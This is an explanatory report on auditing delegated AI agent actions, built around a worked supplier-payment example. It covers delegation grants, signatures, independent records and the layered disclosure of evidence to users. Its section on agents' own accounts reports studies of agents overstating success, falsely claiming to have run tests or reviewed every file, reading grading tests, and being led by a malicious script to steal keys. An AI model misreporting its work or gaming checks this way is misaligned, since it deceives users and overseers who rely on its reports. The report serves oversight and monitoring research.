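When every handover follows the rule, a payment is authorised if it falls within the last grant's scope and time window and nobody has withdrawn any grant in the chain. The payment system then doesn't have to work out where all the scopes overlap.

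The £1,840 payment passes, since £1,840 is below £2,000, £2,000 is below £5,000, and Wednesday is before the end of Friday.

The payment system should refuse a £2,400 payment on the same day, because it is £400 over the payment agent's limit, and record the reason. Maria's own grant does cover £2,400, so the assistant could make a new grant, G3, with a limit of £2,500. It should not edit G2, because the earlier refusal would then look like a mistake. In Nelson's draft, the agent instead asks the user for a "micro-receipt" covering one extra action. Maria would then have to approve an amount that her first grant already allowed.

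A £1,840 payment on Saturday fails the check even if the payment agent's credential doesn't expire until Monday, because Maria's grant has ended and the assistant has no authority left to renew. She could make a new grant on Monday, but it would cover only later payments. If she accepts the Saturday payment anyway, the record should show her acceptance with Monday's date. The company also has to decide whether the grant must be valid when the payment is checked or when it reaches the supplier, because a payment that passes the check on Friday night may not arrive until Monday.

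The proposals differ in how strictly they enforce the time limit. Nelson requires each later receipt's time window to lie inside its parent's. Under RFC 8693, the old token's expiry may influence the new one's, but the exchange creates no tight link between them. Liu and colleagues require the handover to happen while the giver's token is valid, but that does not limit how long the new token lasts. If the assistant obtained a 15-minute token for the payment agent at 23:50 on Friday, the token would last until 00:05 on Saturday unless the server shortened it.

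Comparing scopes can be harder than comparing times. Software can confirm that £2,000 is less than £5,000, but a policy written in a programming language may be too complex for any program to compare with another. Liu and colleagues let the receiving service rely on the server's signature in such cases. Nelson requires each new scope to be strictly narrower than the previous one. In Nelson's format, a basic entry for an allowed action has an operation and a resource but no amount. Maria's grant and the assistant's might both be recorded as "pay, approved suppliers", and the check would reject the handover because the scopes were equal, unless a developer found a way to write the amounts into those fields.

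The narrowing rule also can't enforce a shared budget. Suppose Maria had set a total limit of £10,000 and the assistant gave three agents a limit of £10,000 each. Each grant would be within hers, but together the agents could spend £30,000. To enforce the total, the payment system has to track their combined spending.

### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature is a value that software computes from a text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a holder of the private key signed the text and that it hasn't changed since. If an independent log has timestamped the signed text, the checker also knows that it existed by that time.

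A valid signature on G1 proves that someone with Maria's key signed a grant of £5,000 per invoice. It does not prove that Maria used the key herself, that she read the screen, or that she understood that the limit applied to each invoice rather than to the total.

Nelson's receipts widen this gap, because their scope fields may not contain ordinary language. Maria would read a translation and sign the coded version. If the translation left out "per invoice", her signature would still be valid. Storing the text she saw, as in the example by Liu and colleagues, would at least let a checker compare it with the code she signed.

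That example also shows that agents can broaden a request even when every signature is valid. The user confirms a screen that reads "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The first agent then gives the second authority over cart and inventory operations, and the second asks a third to check the stock of one item. The token includes a note about the step from cart to inventory. A checker can confirm every signature and still not know whether the user would have agreed that managing a cart includes inventory operations.

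An agent's signature is weaker evidence of consent than a person's. Liu and colleagues treat it as explicit consent to a handover, but an agent misled by a forged invoice will sign as readily as any other. Dalugoda's March paper acknowledges a similar limit in its protocol, which can't detect when a malicious instruction has caused a legitimate agent to add a genuine entry with a misleading summary.

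A checker also has to establish from the log of withdrawals whether the grant was still in force, and needs separate evidence that the record is complete. In HDP, each signature covers the entries before it, so changing an early entry invalidates the later signatures. But removing the last entry leaves the other signatures valid, so a record that stopped at the assistant would pass verification even though the payment agent had acted. A "delegation_chain" token prevents this removal because the server's signature covers the whole list.

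### Where the chain breaks

**Shared accounts.** If four people in the finance team use one login to approve grants, a valid signature shows only that one of them, or someone else with the login, approved the grant. A token can also fail to identify the agent. Under RFC 8693, a server that receives the user's token but no token for the agent can issue only an impersonation token, which doesn't name the agent.

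**Missing handovers.** The assistant might give its own token to the payment agent. G2 would then not exist, and the bank would record the assistant as the payer. Liu and colleagues have services check that the receiver in one entry is the giver in the next, which catches a missing entry in the middle but not a handover that no system recorded. A better defence is to tie each token to its holder's private key, so that the payment agent can't use the assistant's token without the assistant's key.

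**Policy changes.** The meaning of a grant can change while its wording stays the same. If a colleague removes a supplier from the approved list on Tuesday, G1 still reads "approved suppliers", so C1 records the version of the list. Maria's roles and permissions might also change if she moves to another department on Wednesday. Nelson's format has an optional fingerprint of the roles and permissions the user held when signing. If these have changed, the default is to allow the action and request a fresh authorisation, but a company can choose to block it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's Authorization Transition Records list the old permission, the new one, and who or what caused the change. The sequence of records shows what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

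**Late withdrawal.** Suppose Maria withdraws her grant at 10:00 on Thursday. RFC 8693 has no general rule for extending the withdrawal to tokens derived from hers. Liu and colleagues treat every later grant in the chain as invalid, but they let services rely on tokens that expire after 5 to 15 minutes instead of checking each time. A payment agent with a new token could therefore keep paying until 10:15. Nelson recommends that withdrawals reach all verifiers within 60 seconds, and requires an agent to abort a destructive action already under way. But Nelson's draft also lets a user withdraw one receipt and leave those below it valid. If Maria chose that option, perhaps without realising its effect, the payment agent could continue until Friday night.

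For a payment at 10:09, the record needs to show when Maria withdrew the grant, when the payment system received notice of the withdrawal, and when the payment was made. Without the time of receipt, an auditor can't tell whether the system failed to act on the notice or hadn't yet received it.

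## Checking the agent's account against independent records

The line "Invoice 2207 paid" on Maria's screen can be false even if every grant in her chain is valid. The signed grants show what the payment agent was authorised to do. If the display takes its account of what the agent did from the agent's closing message, that account is only as accurate as a language model's description of its own work.

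Delegation adds another weak point, because Maria's assistant didn't make the payment and may know about it only from the payment agent's message. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Three sources for one statement

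A display can draw on the agent's account, on the log of calls it issued, or on a recorder outside the agent.

| Source | What writes it | What it can show about Maria's payment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account | The model | What the agent reported | Whether the report is true |
| Log of calls | Usually the software that runs the agent's tools | That the agent called the payment tool for £1,840, and what the tool returned | What the call set off |
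| Outside recorder | A monitor on the computer, or the bank | Programs, files and connections; at the bank, whether money moved | Anything beyond its own view |

Researchers differ on how far to trust the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) treats it as an independent record because the agent doesn't compose it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the agent's record of itself, which is good evidence only if the agent cooperates. A log that the agent cannot edit is strong evidence that a call took place, but it may reveal little about the call's effects.

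### Plans, actions and closing reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. They sorted the contents of the agent's stated plan, its log of calls and its final message into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and then compared the three. To measure what the final message left out, they split it into claims and matched each claim to at most one logged action. Rules matched claims that named a file or command, and a language model handled most of the others.

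On average, reports omitted 90.6% of the actions. This figure overstates how much they left out, because each claim could match only one action. "Updated the settings files" might fairly describe ten edits and still count as one. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions, however honest the report. A second measure gave a similar result. A model that saw only the report and tried to reconstruct the types of action scored 0.20 out of 1, partly because the reports were so short.

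The comparison with plans is more useful to a checker. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions (rank correlation 0.55). If Maria's assistant planned to compare the invoice with a purchase order and then skipped that step, a report that matched the plan would be poor evidence that the comparison took place. However, the finding is about the sequence of actions a report implies and doesn't show that particular claims were false.

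The study also used a language model to estimate the rate of unsupported claims, which came out at 35.3%, but this measure failed validation. When the researchers judged 99 of the claims by hand, they agreed with the model on only 56%. The model classed 67% of the sample as supported, while the researchers classed 36% as supported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. In one hand-checked case, the agent's report included the claim "All tests pass", though the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

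*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate from the same collection. The researchers checked 435 reports by hand and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so the two judgements were not independent.

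A separate set contained 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user got the same errors again. A log entry would have confirmed that the agent made the edit, but it would not have revealed this failure.

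Yang and colleagues also built an automated checker that compares a report with the preceding records. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than a model simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Such a checker could screen reports before a person reads them, though it can't find a problem that left no trace in the records it receives.

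Smyth and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that an agent had reviewed every file it was asked to. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agent did not open every file, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. The agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Nobody had attacked the agents or told them to conceal anything. The rates may differ for payments, which none of these studies examined.

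### Recording effects from outside the agent

AgentSpy runs an agent inside an isolated virtual machine and records its system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. It also records network traffic. The monitoring covers every program the agent starts and needs no cooperation from the agent.

Bühler and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a malicious set of instructions for checking citations, which tells the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes data. The agent's log contains one command, which finished successfully. The system calls show that the script also opened the user's private login keys and connected to an attacker's server.

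The researchers tested whether these records capture real differences in behaviour by having three models attempt 77 tasks three times each. AgentSpy summarised every run by the commands, files and network addresses involved. In 92.2% of comparisons, runs of the same task were more alike than sets of runs that included another task.

Two researchers then inspected the summaries for 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 (18.2%), including six in which the agent read the grading tests. In 15 (17.0%), the agent reached its result without some or all of the guidance that came with the task. What counts as unrelated is debatable, since one flagged case was a web search during a citation check, which a user might consider sensible.

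In a security test with five kinds of malicious script, the agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy's fixed rules detected 14 of the 18 and raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without such behaviour. All four misses involved a script that added an attacker's address to a project's settings. No rule applied because the agent had permission to edit the folder containing those settings and never sent anything to the address. The monitoring caused no significant slowdown, although ten runs per condition could have revealed only a large one.

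A monitor like this on the payment agent's computer could record a connection to the bank. It could not show whether the bank moved the money, because that happens on the bank's own systems, so Maria needs the bank's record to check.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the finished agents' claims with effect logs, system state and output files. In its editing tasks, 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent contained a contradiction between the claims and these records. *AgentSWE* also warns that a "completed" entry in the effect log does not show that the workspace reached the intended state. Similarly, "transfer request completed" might mean only that the bank received the request.

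### Finding the decisions worth checking

When records are long, a checker also has to find the few decisions that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors could find them. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 software-engineering examples each. They compared monitors given the original material with monitors given an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). EBG uses fixed rules to group related evidence, such as a request, the resulting action and the agent's response, and keeps references to the originals.

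| Part | How the researchers identified the decisions | Best score, original material | Best score, EBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | They deleted 484 requirements from task documents, leaving choices in the code that the documents no longer covered | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | They made 500 changes that altered documented behaviour but passed the existing tests | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | They traced users' objections in real sessions back to the agent's decision, and hid the objections from the monitor | 0.51 | 0.52 |

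The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the best of eight models identified the decisions. Each part has its own scoring rule, so scores cannot be compared across rows. Two human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the reference answers. EBG helped more with locating evidence. In SilentSwap, the best location score rose from 0.56 to 0.71.

A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 examples per part that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. In FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna with EBG flagged 94% of the first group and 84% of the second, so a user would learn very little from its warnings. GLM-5.3 had a false-alarm rate of 16% but found only 54% of the decisions. The models ran with reasoning off or low in the main test and might do better at higher settings. FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to.

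### Tying an output to its delegation chain

Suppose an outside payments company runs the payment agent. Before relying on the message "Invoice 2207 paid", a checker may want to confirm that it came from that company and that Maria's company had delegated the task. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose a way to check both.

The software hosting the agent computes a hash of each output. It then signs a record containing the hash, the company's identity, an expiry time and a reference to the parent record in the delegation chain. The agent never holds the signing key. A checker recomputes the hash from the message received, verifies the signature against a list of trusted companies' keys, and follows the chain back to its start.

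Both companies sign a handover between them. If only the payments company signed, someone who stole its key could forge a task from Maria's company. Requiring Maria's company to sign too prevents this, but the company must keep a system online to do so, and the handover fails if that system rejects the request or doesn't respond.

In tests, the software rejected all 27,000 invalid records that Liu and Yu gave it. In a live workflow with a local language model, all 30 tasks with signatures from two companies passed verification. These tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without any signed evidence.

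A successful check shows that the payments company's software released those exact words and that both companies approved the handover, but not that the words are true or that the payment complied with Maria's limits. The check also relies on the hosting software working as intended, and it fails if an attacker has both companies' keys. A signed message comes with better evidence of its origin, but it is still the agent's account. If a forged invoice tricked the agent into paying a fraudster, the agent's report of the payment could still carry a valid signature.

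### Four labels for displayed statements

A display can keep these kinds of evidence apart by marking each statement with one of four labels:

- Observed: a record that the agent did not write and cannot alter shows that the statement is true.
- Reported by the agent: the agent's account is the only support.
- Contradicted: an independent record conflicts with the agent's account of the same thing at the same time.
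- Unknown: the agent has made no claim, and the available records don't settle the matter.

The label should include its source and time. It must also cover only one statement, because "paid" can mean that the agent requested a payment, that the bank completed it, or that the supplier received it. In their benchmark, Sun and colleagues similarly treat a tool call without a confirmed result as proof only of an attempt.

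If a complete log of commands contains no test run, it contradicts "I ran the tests" but not "the tests pass", which may still be true. The second claim should be labelled "reported by the agent", with a note that the log contains no test run. Yang and colleagues likewise separate claims that evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond the evidence, and leave a claim unresolved when the records can't establish the relevant facts.

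Now suppose that Maria's record contains everything up to the payment entry, A1, but the bank's confirmation, R1, never arrives. The payment agent's closing message is "Invoice 2207 paid." The display should show:

| Statement | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The £1,840 payment was within the limits in force | Observed | Payment system's check, C1, 11:15 |
| The payment system sent the payment order to the bank | Observed | Payment system's entry, A1, 11:15 |
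| The bank completed the payment | Reported by the agent | Closing message; no bank confirmation |
| The supplier received the money | Unknown | No record from the supplier or its bank |

Maria should not assume that the payment failed because the confirmation is missing. If the assistant assumed this and retried the payment, the supplier could receive £3,680 in total, and a check on the size of each payment alone would allow both. Before any retry, the payment system should check the status of the original order with the bank.

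If the bank replies that it is holding the transfer for a fraud check, the third label changes to "contradicted", and the display should keep the agent's message next to the bank's reply. If the bank confirms the payment, the label changes to "observed". The fourth statement stays "unknown" until the supplier or its bank confirms receipt.

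## Choosing what appears first and what stays one step away

Maria can read the record of her £1,840 payment in a minute or two, but most records are longer. The coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed had a median of 59 actions, and someone in Maria's job may have dozens of payments to look over in a day. A designer therefore has to decide which facts to show at once and which to show only after a click.

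### Full disclosure or a brief default

The argument for full disclosure is that every summary leaves things out, and the company that runs or sells the agent usually decides what. It may prefer the version that makes the agent look good. In the Medicare case, for example, a heading that named only the research task would have hidden the intrusion. Someone who checks the whole record can notice a problem that the designer never thought of. Auditors, journalists and affected people can also hold the company to account without relying on its selection of facts.

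A short display can also omit the fact a decision depends on. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people approved or refused agents' actions. Those who saw only a brief description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log.

Even with a full log, about a third of the unsafe requests still got through. The argument for a brief default is that readers have limited attention and miss important facts among routine ones. If entry 43 of 59 showed that the payment agent had exceeded its limit, Maria might miss it even though the record was complete. Full disclosure also leaves the selection to the reader, and a tired reader will read only some of the 59 entries and may skip the one that matters.

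Older research on permission screens and warnings points the same way. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few users paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens that appear when they install an app. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effect of a warning depends strongly on its design. Later work on AI explanations, by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), suggests that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's output when it is wrong (overreliance), unless the explanations make the output easier to verify. All of this work predates the current generation of agents.

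*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model's explanations of warnings from tools that scan program code for security flaws. In the first study, 20 students and professionals compared these explanations with the output of an existing tool. Thirteen preferred the explanations, but participants found them too long and wanted the verdict first, with the cause and remedy available on request. The explanations did not make participants significantly better at telling real flaws from false alarms.

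The researchers then shortened the explanations, but practitioners at a workshop still complained of too much text. Johnson and colleagues concluded that structure matters as well as length, so they put the essentials first and let readers open the rest. In a test with 24 people, the redesigned tool scored 85.0 out of 100 for usability, up from 77.3, and the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher. Participants were no better at judging whether a warning was real, and their trust did not change. The new version also had an agent that read the surrounding code before explaining anything, so the better fixes may not be due to the new structure.

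### How many people open the next layer

Layered disclosure shows a short view by default and lets checkers reach fuller detail in steps. It seems to suit both Maria, who gets a short answer, and the checkers, who can still reach the evidence. Participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in chatbot replies, found the information easier to understand in layers than all at once, but engaged with it less when reaching it took more effort. The main objection to layers follows from this second finding, since a fact behind a button doesn't help people who never press it.

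Several studies have counted how often people look further:

- Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, ran an experiment with 202 people. Three of its four groups saw labels about the origin of news images, with an explanation one click away. The click rates were 2%, 4% and 6%, depending on the label.
- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on references at rates below 25% for every chatbot. The highest click rate was about 12%.
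- *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) tested ways of presenting a chatbot's sources with 394 people, most of whom never clicked through to a source.
- *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with an AI-written summary. The data came from 900 US adults who agreed to share their browsing activity, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*.

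Most of these people had little reason to check anything, whereas Maria is responsible for her company's money. Software practitioners may look further, since most of the ones Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they checked an agent's reasoning or logs. But the students in the chatbot study were told to judge accuracy and still seldom opened a reference.

A low click rate may also mean that people have already seen enough. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, people clicked least, 0.32 times on average, when hovering over a source gave them a preview, which may have told them what they needed. They clicked most, 0.85 times, when they had to expand a list to see any details. More clicks do not necessarily mean better understanding, either. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) studied a tool for assessing fairness and found that hover and click counts did not correlate with how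 well people understood it. Some people hovered because they were curious and others because they were confused. Several of those who hurried past the explanations were overconfident.

A layer of evidence may do harm if people never open it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which found that people were more confident in their answers when an AI system supplied sources. Checking those sources improved their decisions about when to rely on the system, though some overreliance remained. A "View evidence" button could likewise reassure Maria even if she never presses it.

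How much low opening rates matter depends on what the lower layers are for. Holding a company to account may require only one person to open the record and report a problem. If each of *n* checkers independently opens it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 4%, that chance is 87% for 50 checkers but only 4% for one. A news photograph may have thousands of viewers, while Maria may be the only person who ever looks at the payment to her supplier. Layers that work well for public accountability can therefore still leave her uninformed. Any fact that should change what she does next belongs in the default view.

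### Four levels of disclosure for media

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has worked out a detailed scheme of layers for photographs, video and other media. Its open standard attaches a signed record of a file's *provenance*, meaning its origin and later edits. C2PA's *User Experience Guidance for Implementers* strongly recommends four levels of disclosure, and each has a rough equivalent for an agent's action:

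| Level | For a photograph or video | For an agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small icon or line of text showing that provenance information exists and whether it is valid | The outcome, whether it was within the agent's authority, and any exception |
| 2 | A short summary: who signed the record, when, how the file began and what sources it used | Answers to the six questions about the action, each with its evidence |
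| 3 | The full history of edits, source files and people involved, which the viewer can navigate and filter | Every grant and action in order, with the documents behind them |
| 4 | All the technical data, usually in a separate tool for journalists, forensic experts and legal teams | Signed originals, credentials and raw logs, in a tool for auditors and investigators |

C2PA advises designers to help people make informed judgements instead of telling them that an image is authentic. At levels 2 and 3, it asks designers to distinguish information the signer created from information gathered elsewhere, with wording such as "Recorded by the capture device" or "Entered by the creator". This is similar to distinguishing "observed" from "reported by the agent", although the signer of a media record may still be wrong.

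Level 1 needs more changes. An icon showing that a valid record exists may be enough beside a photograph, but Maria wants to know what happened to the money. C2PA recommends leaving redactions and updates to the record out of level 1 because they could confuse people. This makes sense when someone has removed a photographer's name for privacy, but if someone has removed a grant from the record of a payment, Maria should see that immediately.

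The guidance also warns that the name of an edit may not reveal whether it mattered. "Cropped" does not tell a viewer whether the crop changed the meaning of a photograph, so the guidance suggests highlighting the affected area. Similarly, if an agent changed a supplier's bank account number, the display should show that change rather than just "updated supplier record".

### What experiments with media labels measured

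Much of the experimental evidence on such displays comes from labels on news and images. None of the experiments below showed anyone a grant or a delegation chain, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

In the largest study, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), Trattner, Forstner and colleagues recruited 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Each participant saw three article previews from a highly trusted news source and three from a less trusted one. The images had no label, a logo only, a label with source details such as the date and place, or a full label that added verification details and a description of the edits. Participants then rated the statement "I generally trust information from [news source]" from 1 to 7. They also rated how clear it was who had created the image, when, and how it had been edited.

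| Label | Change in trust in the source | Change in perceived transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.37 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +1.51 |
| Full details | +0.50 | +2.01 |

Both columns compare the label with no label on a seven-point scale. The full label produced the highest trust in all three countries, but the logo alone did not raise trust in the US. Less trusted sources gained slightly more trust. Perceived transparency rose much more than trust, as one might expect when a label supplies the facts that the transparency questions cover.

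These results show that people tend to trust a source more when it provides more details. The experiment had no condition with faulty provenance, so it did not test whether people can tell sound provenance from faulty provenance. A useful label should increase the difference between average trust in items with sound provenance and average trust in items with faulty provenance. A label that adds 0.50 to both averages would raise trust without helping people tell the two apart.

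Trattner and colleagues could verify little about how the images had been edited, so they used the same placeholder text in the edit sections. They also made up some other details that were not publicly available. Participants had no way to know this, and trust was highest for the label with the fullest account of the edits, even though that account was a placeholder.

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether labels moved people towards the truth. In the experiment, 595 people in the US and UK rated claims about nine images and videos in a mock social media feed, first without provenance information and then with it. When the provenance revealed that someone had combined several images to deceive viewers, ratings moved 0.82 to 0.92 points towards the truth on a five-point scale.

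Flaws in the provenance record made people's ratings of honest items less accurate. An "incomplete" mark, which meant that someone had edited the file without updating its record, moved ratings 0.45 points away from the truth. An "invalid" mark, which meant that someone had tampered with the record, moved them 1.24 points away. People seemed to treat a problem with the record as a problem with the picture. They still rated their understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5, though one participant was unsure whether "invalid" meant that the item had failed a check or that the check itself had gone wrong.

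The same confusion could affect Maria. If the assistant's grant to the payment agent is missing from the record, she might conclude that the payment was fraudulent when the software had only failed to save an entry. She could also make the opposite mistake and read "authorised" as "correct". In the study by Forstner and colleagues, 44% of participants thought that a label about an image rated the trustworthiness of the whole article. Similarly, an authorised payment can be within every limit and still be based on a forged invoice.

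Some participants in the social media experiment asked for green, amber and red marks, but Feng and colleagues suggest that early displays might avoid colour because viewers may take it as a verdict on the content. They also kept each provenance panel to two or three entries, since people in pilot studies found longer panels too confusing. The full history of Maria's payment, set out below, has eight entries.

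A warning can also have too little effect. In *Usable News Authentication*, Francis, Barwulor and colleagues (2024) had 160 people each use one of four displays of an article's provenance. The display was either simple visual indicators or a technical log of hashes, shown either on the article's own page or on a separate site. When all the provenance checks succeeded, trust did not differ significantly between the four displays. When all the checks failed, average trust in the article was 3.78 out of 5 for people who saw visual indicators on the article's page, but between 2.78 and 3.00 for the other three groups.

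Francis and colleagues see the higher trust in the article as a strength of the on-page visual design. For a checker it looks more like a defect, because people kept trusting the article even though the display showed that verification had failed. Each design had only about 40 users, and the experiment doesn't explain the difference in trust. Still, a friendlier display could make a failed authority check easier to overlook.

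More detail doesn't necessarily change what people believe or do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed AI-generated images to 105 people, mostly undergraduates. The shortest label was just "AI-generated". A longer one added a description and the model's name, and the fullest also included a warning that the image might not represent real events accurately. On a five-point scale, participants rated the fullest label 0.70 points clearer and 1.15 points more informative than the shortest. The labels made no significant difference to how believable people found the images, or to whether they intended to share them or look for more information.

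The subject of the image had a larger effect, with participants 0.19 points more inclined to seek further information about high-stakes images, such as protests, than about low-stakes ones, such as mountains. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs in a larger experiment with 911 people. Trust in the label varied with its design, but intentions to like, comment on or share the content did not change significantly.

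*Helping users to assess content online*, a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports an experiment that measured whether people could identify false content. Combining labels with tools that people could use themselves worked best, and the tools alone generally outperformed the labels alone. None of these measures significantly reduced trust in true information. The experiment took place in a simulated environment, but the ability to identify false content is closer to what a checker needs than a rating of trust.

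### Maria's payment in four layers

The four levels could look like this for the £1,840 payment, assuming the bank has confirmed the transfer and Maria has not used the payment agent before.

**Layer 1: the default view**

```
Your assistant paid £1,840 to an approved supplier for invoice 2207.
The payment was within the limits you set and was approved by a rule, not by a person.
This was the first time your assistant used a payment agent.
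You cannot undo the payment yourself, but the bank may be able to recall it.
```

[See details]
```

The second line mentions limits because the payment system checked them. It doesn't include the word "verified" or a green tick because Maria might take either to mean that the invoice was genuine.

**Layer 2: the summary**

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | You did: "Pay our approved suppliers, up to £5,000 an invoice, until Friday." | Observed: your instruction, Monday 09:00 |
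| Which agent acted? | The payment agent, on a task from your assistant | Observed: the assistant's grant and the payment entry |
| What did its authority cover? | Approved suppliers, up to £2,000 per invoice, until Friday at 23:59 | Observed: both grants, in force on Wednesday at 11:15 |
| Who or what approved it? | A rule in the payment system | Observed: the system's check, 11:15 |
| What did the agent do? | It paid £1,840, and the bank completed the transfer | Observed: the bank's confirmation, 11:16 |
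| Has the supplier received the money? | Not confirmed | Unknown: no record from the supplier or its bank |
| Can anyone undo it? | The bank may be able to recall the money. Cancelling your permission stops only later payments. | Unknown: nobody has asked the bank |

**Layer 3: the full history**

| Time (UTC) | Event | What Maria can open |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | You gave the instruction | Your exact words |
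| Mon 09:02 | You let the assistant pay approved suppliers, up to £5,000 per invoice, until Friday at 23:59 | The screen you confirmed |
| Wed 11:12 | The assistant read invoice 2207 and found the supplier on the approved list | The invoice and the list entry |
| Wed 11:14 | The assistant let the payment agent pay the same suppliers, up to £2,000 per invoice, until Friday at 23:59 | The two grants side by side |
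| Wed 11:15 | The payment system checked the amount, the supplier and both grants, and allowed the payment | The rule and each result |
| Wed 11:15 | The payment agent paid £1,840 | The payment order |
| Wed 11:16 | The bank completed the transfer | The bank's confirmation |
| Wed 11:16 | The payment agent reported "Invoice 2207 paid." | The message, marked as the agent's own report |

Each row should also link to the entries it depends on, so that Maria can move from the payment to its grant and back.

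**Layer 4: the technical record**

- The signed originals of both grants, the keys that verify them and the results of verification
- The payment agent's credential, including the "act" claim that names the assistant
- The identity of the running copy, copy 7, and the version of its instructions
- Version 31 of the supplier list and the version of the payment rule in force
- Every tool call with its full inputs and outputs, and everything the agents read beforehand
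- The log of withdrawals, with the time at which each system received notice
- The bank's transaction reference and its original response
- Any later corrections to the record, with their authors and times

Maria will rarely need the fourth layer, but an investigator might start there. The supplier should have access to much less than any of these layers contain.

### When a hidden fact moves to the default view

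The third and fourth lines of Maria's default view would normally sit lower down. They appear there because of a rule for promoting facts. A fact should move into the default view when:

- the authority for any step was missing, had expired or did not cover the action, or the records cannot confirm it;
- the action had an effect that nobody can reliably undo; or
- the handover was unusual, for example because it involved an agent new to the principal or another organisation.

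Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should apply the rule to the records, because an agent that wrote its own default view could leave out that it had exceeded its limit. The promoted line should also state the specific problem, since "Attention needed" would leave Maria to find it herself.

| Condition | Line in the default view | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Authority exceeded | "£2,400 paid: £400 over the payment agent's limit." | One experiment on a related design, with an uncertain result |
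| Authority missing or unconfirmed | "No record shows who authorised the payment agent. The payment may still be valid." | Design judgement; the wording draws on media experiments |
| Authority expired | "Paid on Saturday. Your permission ended on Friday at 23:59." | Design judgement |
| Effect that nobody can undo | "The bank cannot recall this payment." | Design judgement, with indirect support |
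| Unusual handover | "First payment through this agent." | Design judgement |

The closest test of the rule is the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues. One display quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps just above the decision buttons. People who used it approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, while those who saw the same facts in a time-ordered log approved 32.5%. After statistical adjustment, the plausible effect ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the display may have made no difference. The participants were also deciding whether to approve actions that had not yet happened, whereas Maria is looking at a finished payment.

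Their system keeps "unknown" separate from "violation", and a default view should do the same. Participants in the experiment by Feng and colleagues reacted strongly to "incomplete" and "invalid" marks, which suggests that without this separation Maria might treat a gap in the record as proof of wrongdoing. The table therefore includes the sentence "The payment may still be valid", although nobody has tested whether that wording prevents the mistake.

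The evidence for showing irreversible effects first is indirect. In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, students most wanted an agent to ask before sending an email, which they could not take back. Their wish to be asked doesn't show that they would notice a line on a screen. None of these experiments tested a display that showed an expired grant or an unusual handover first.

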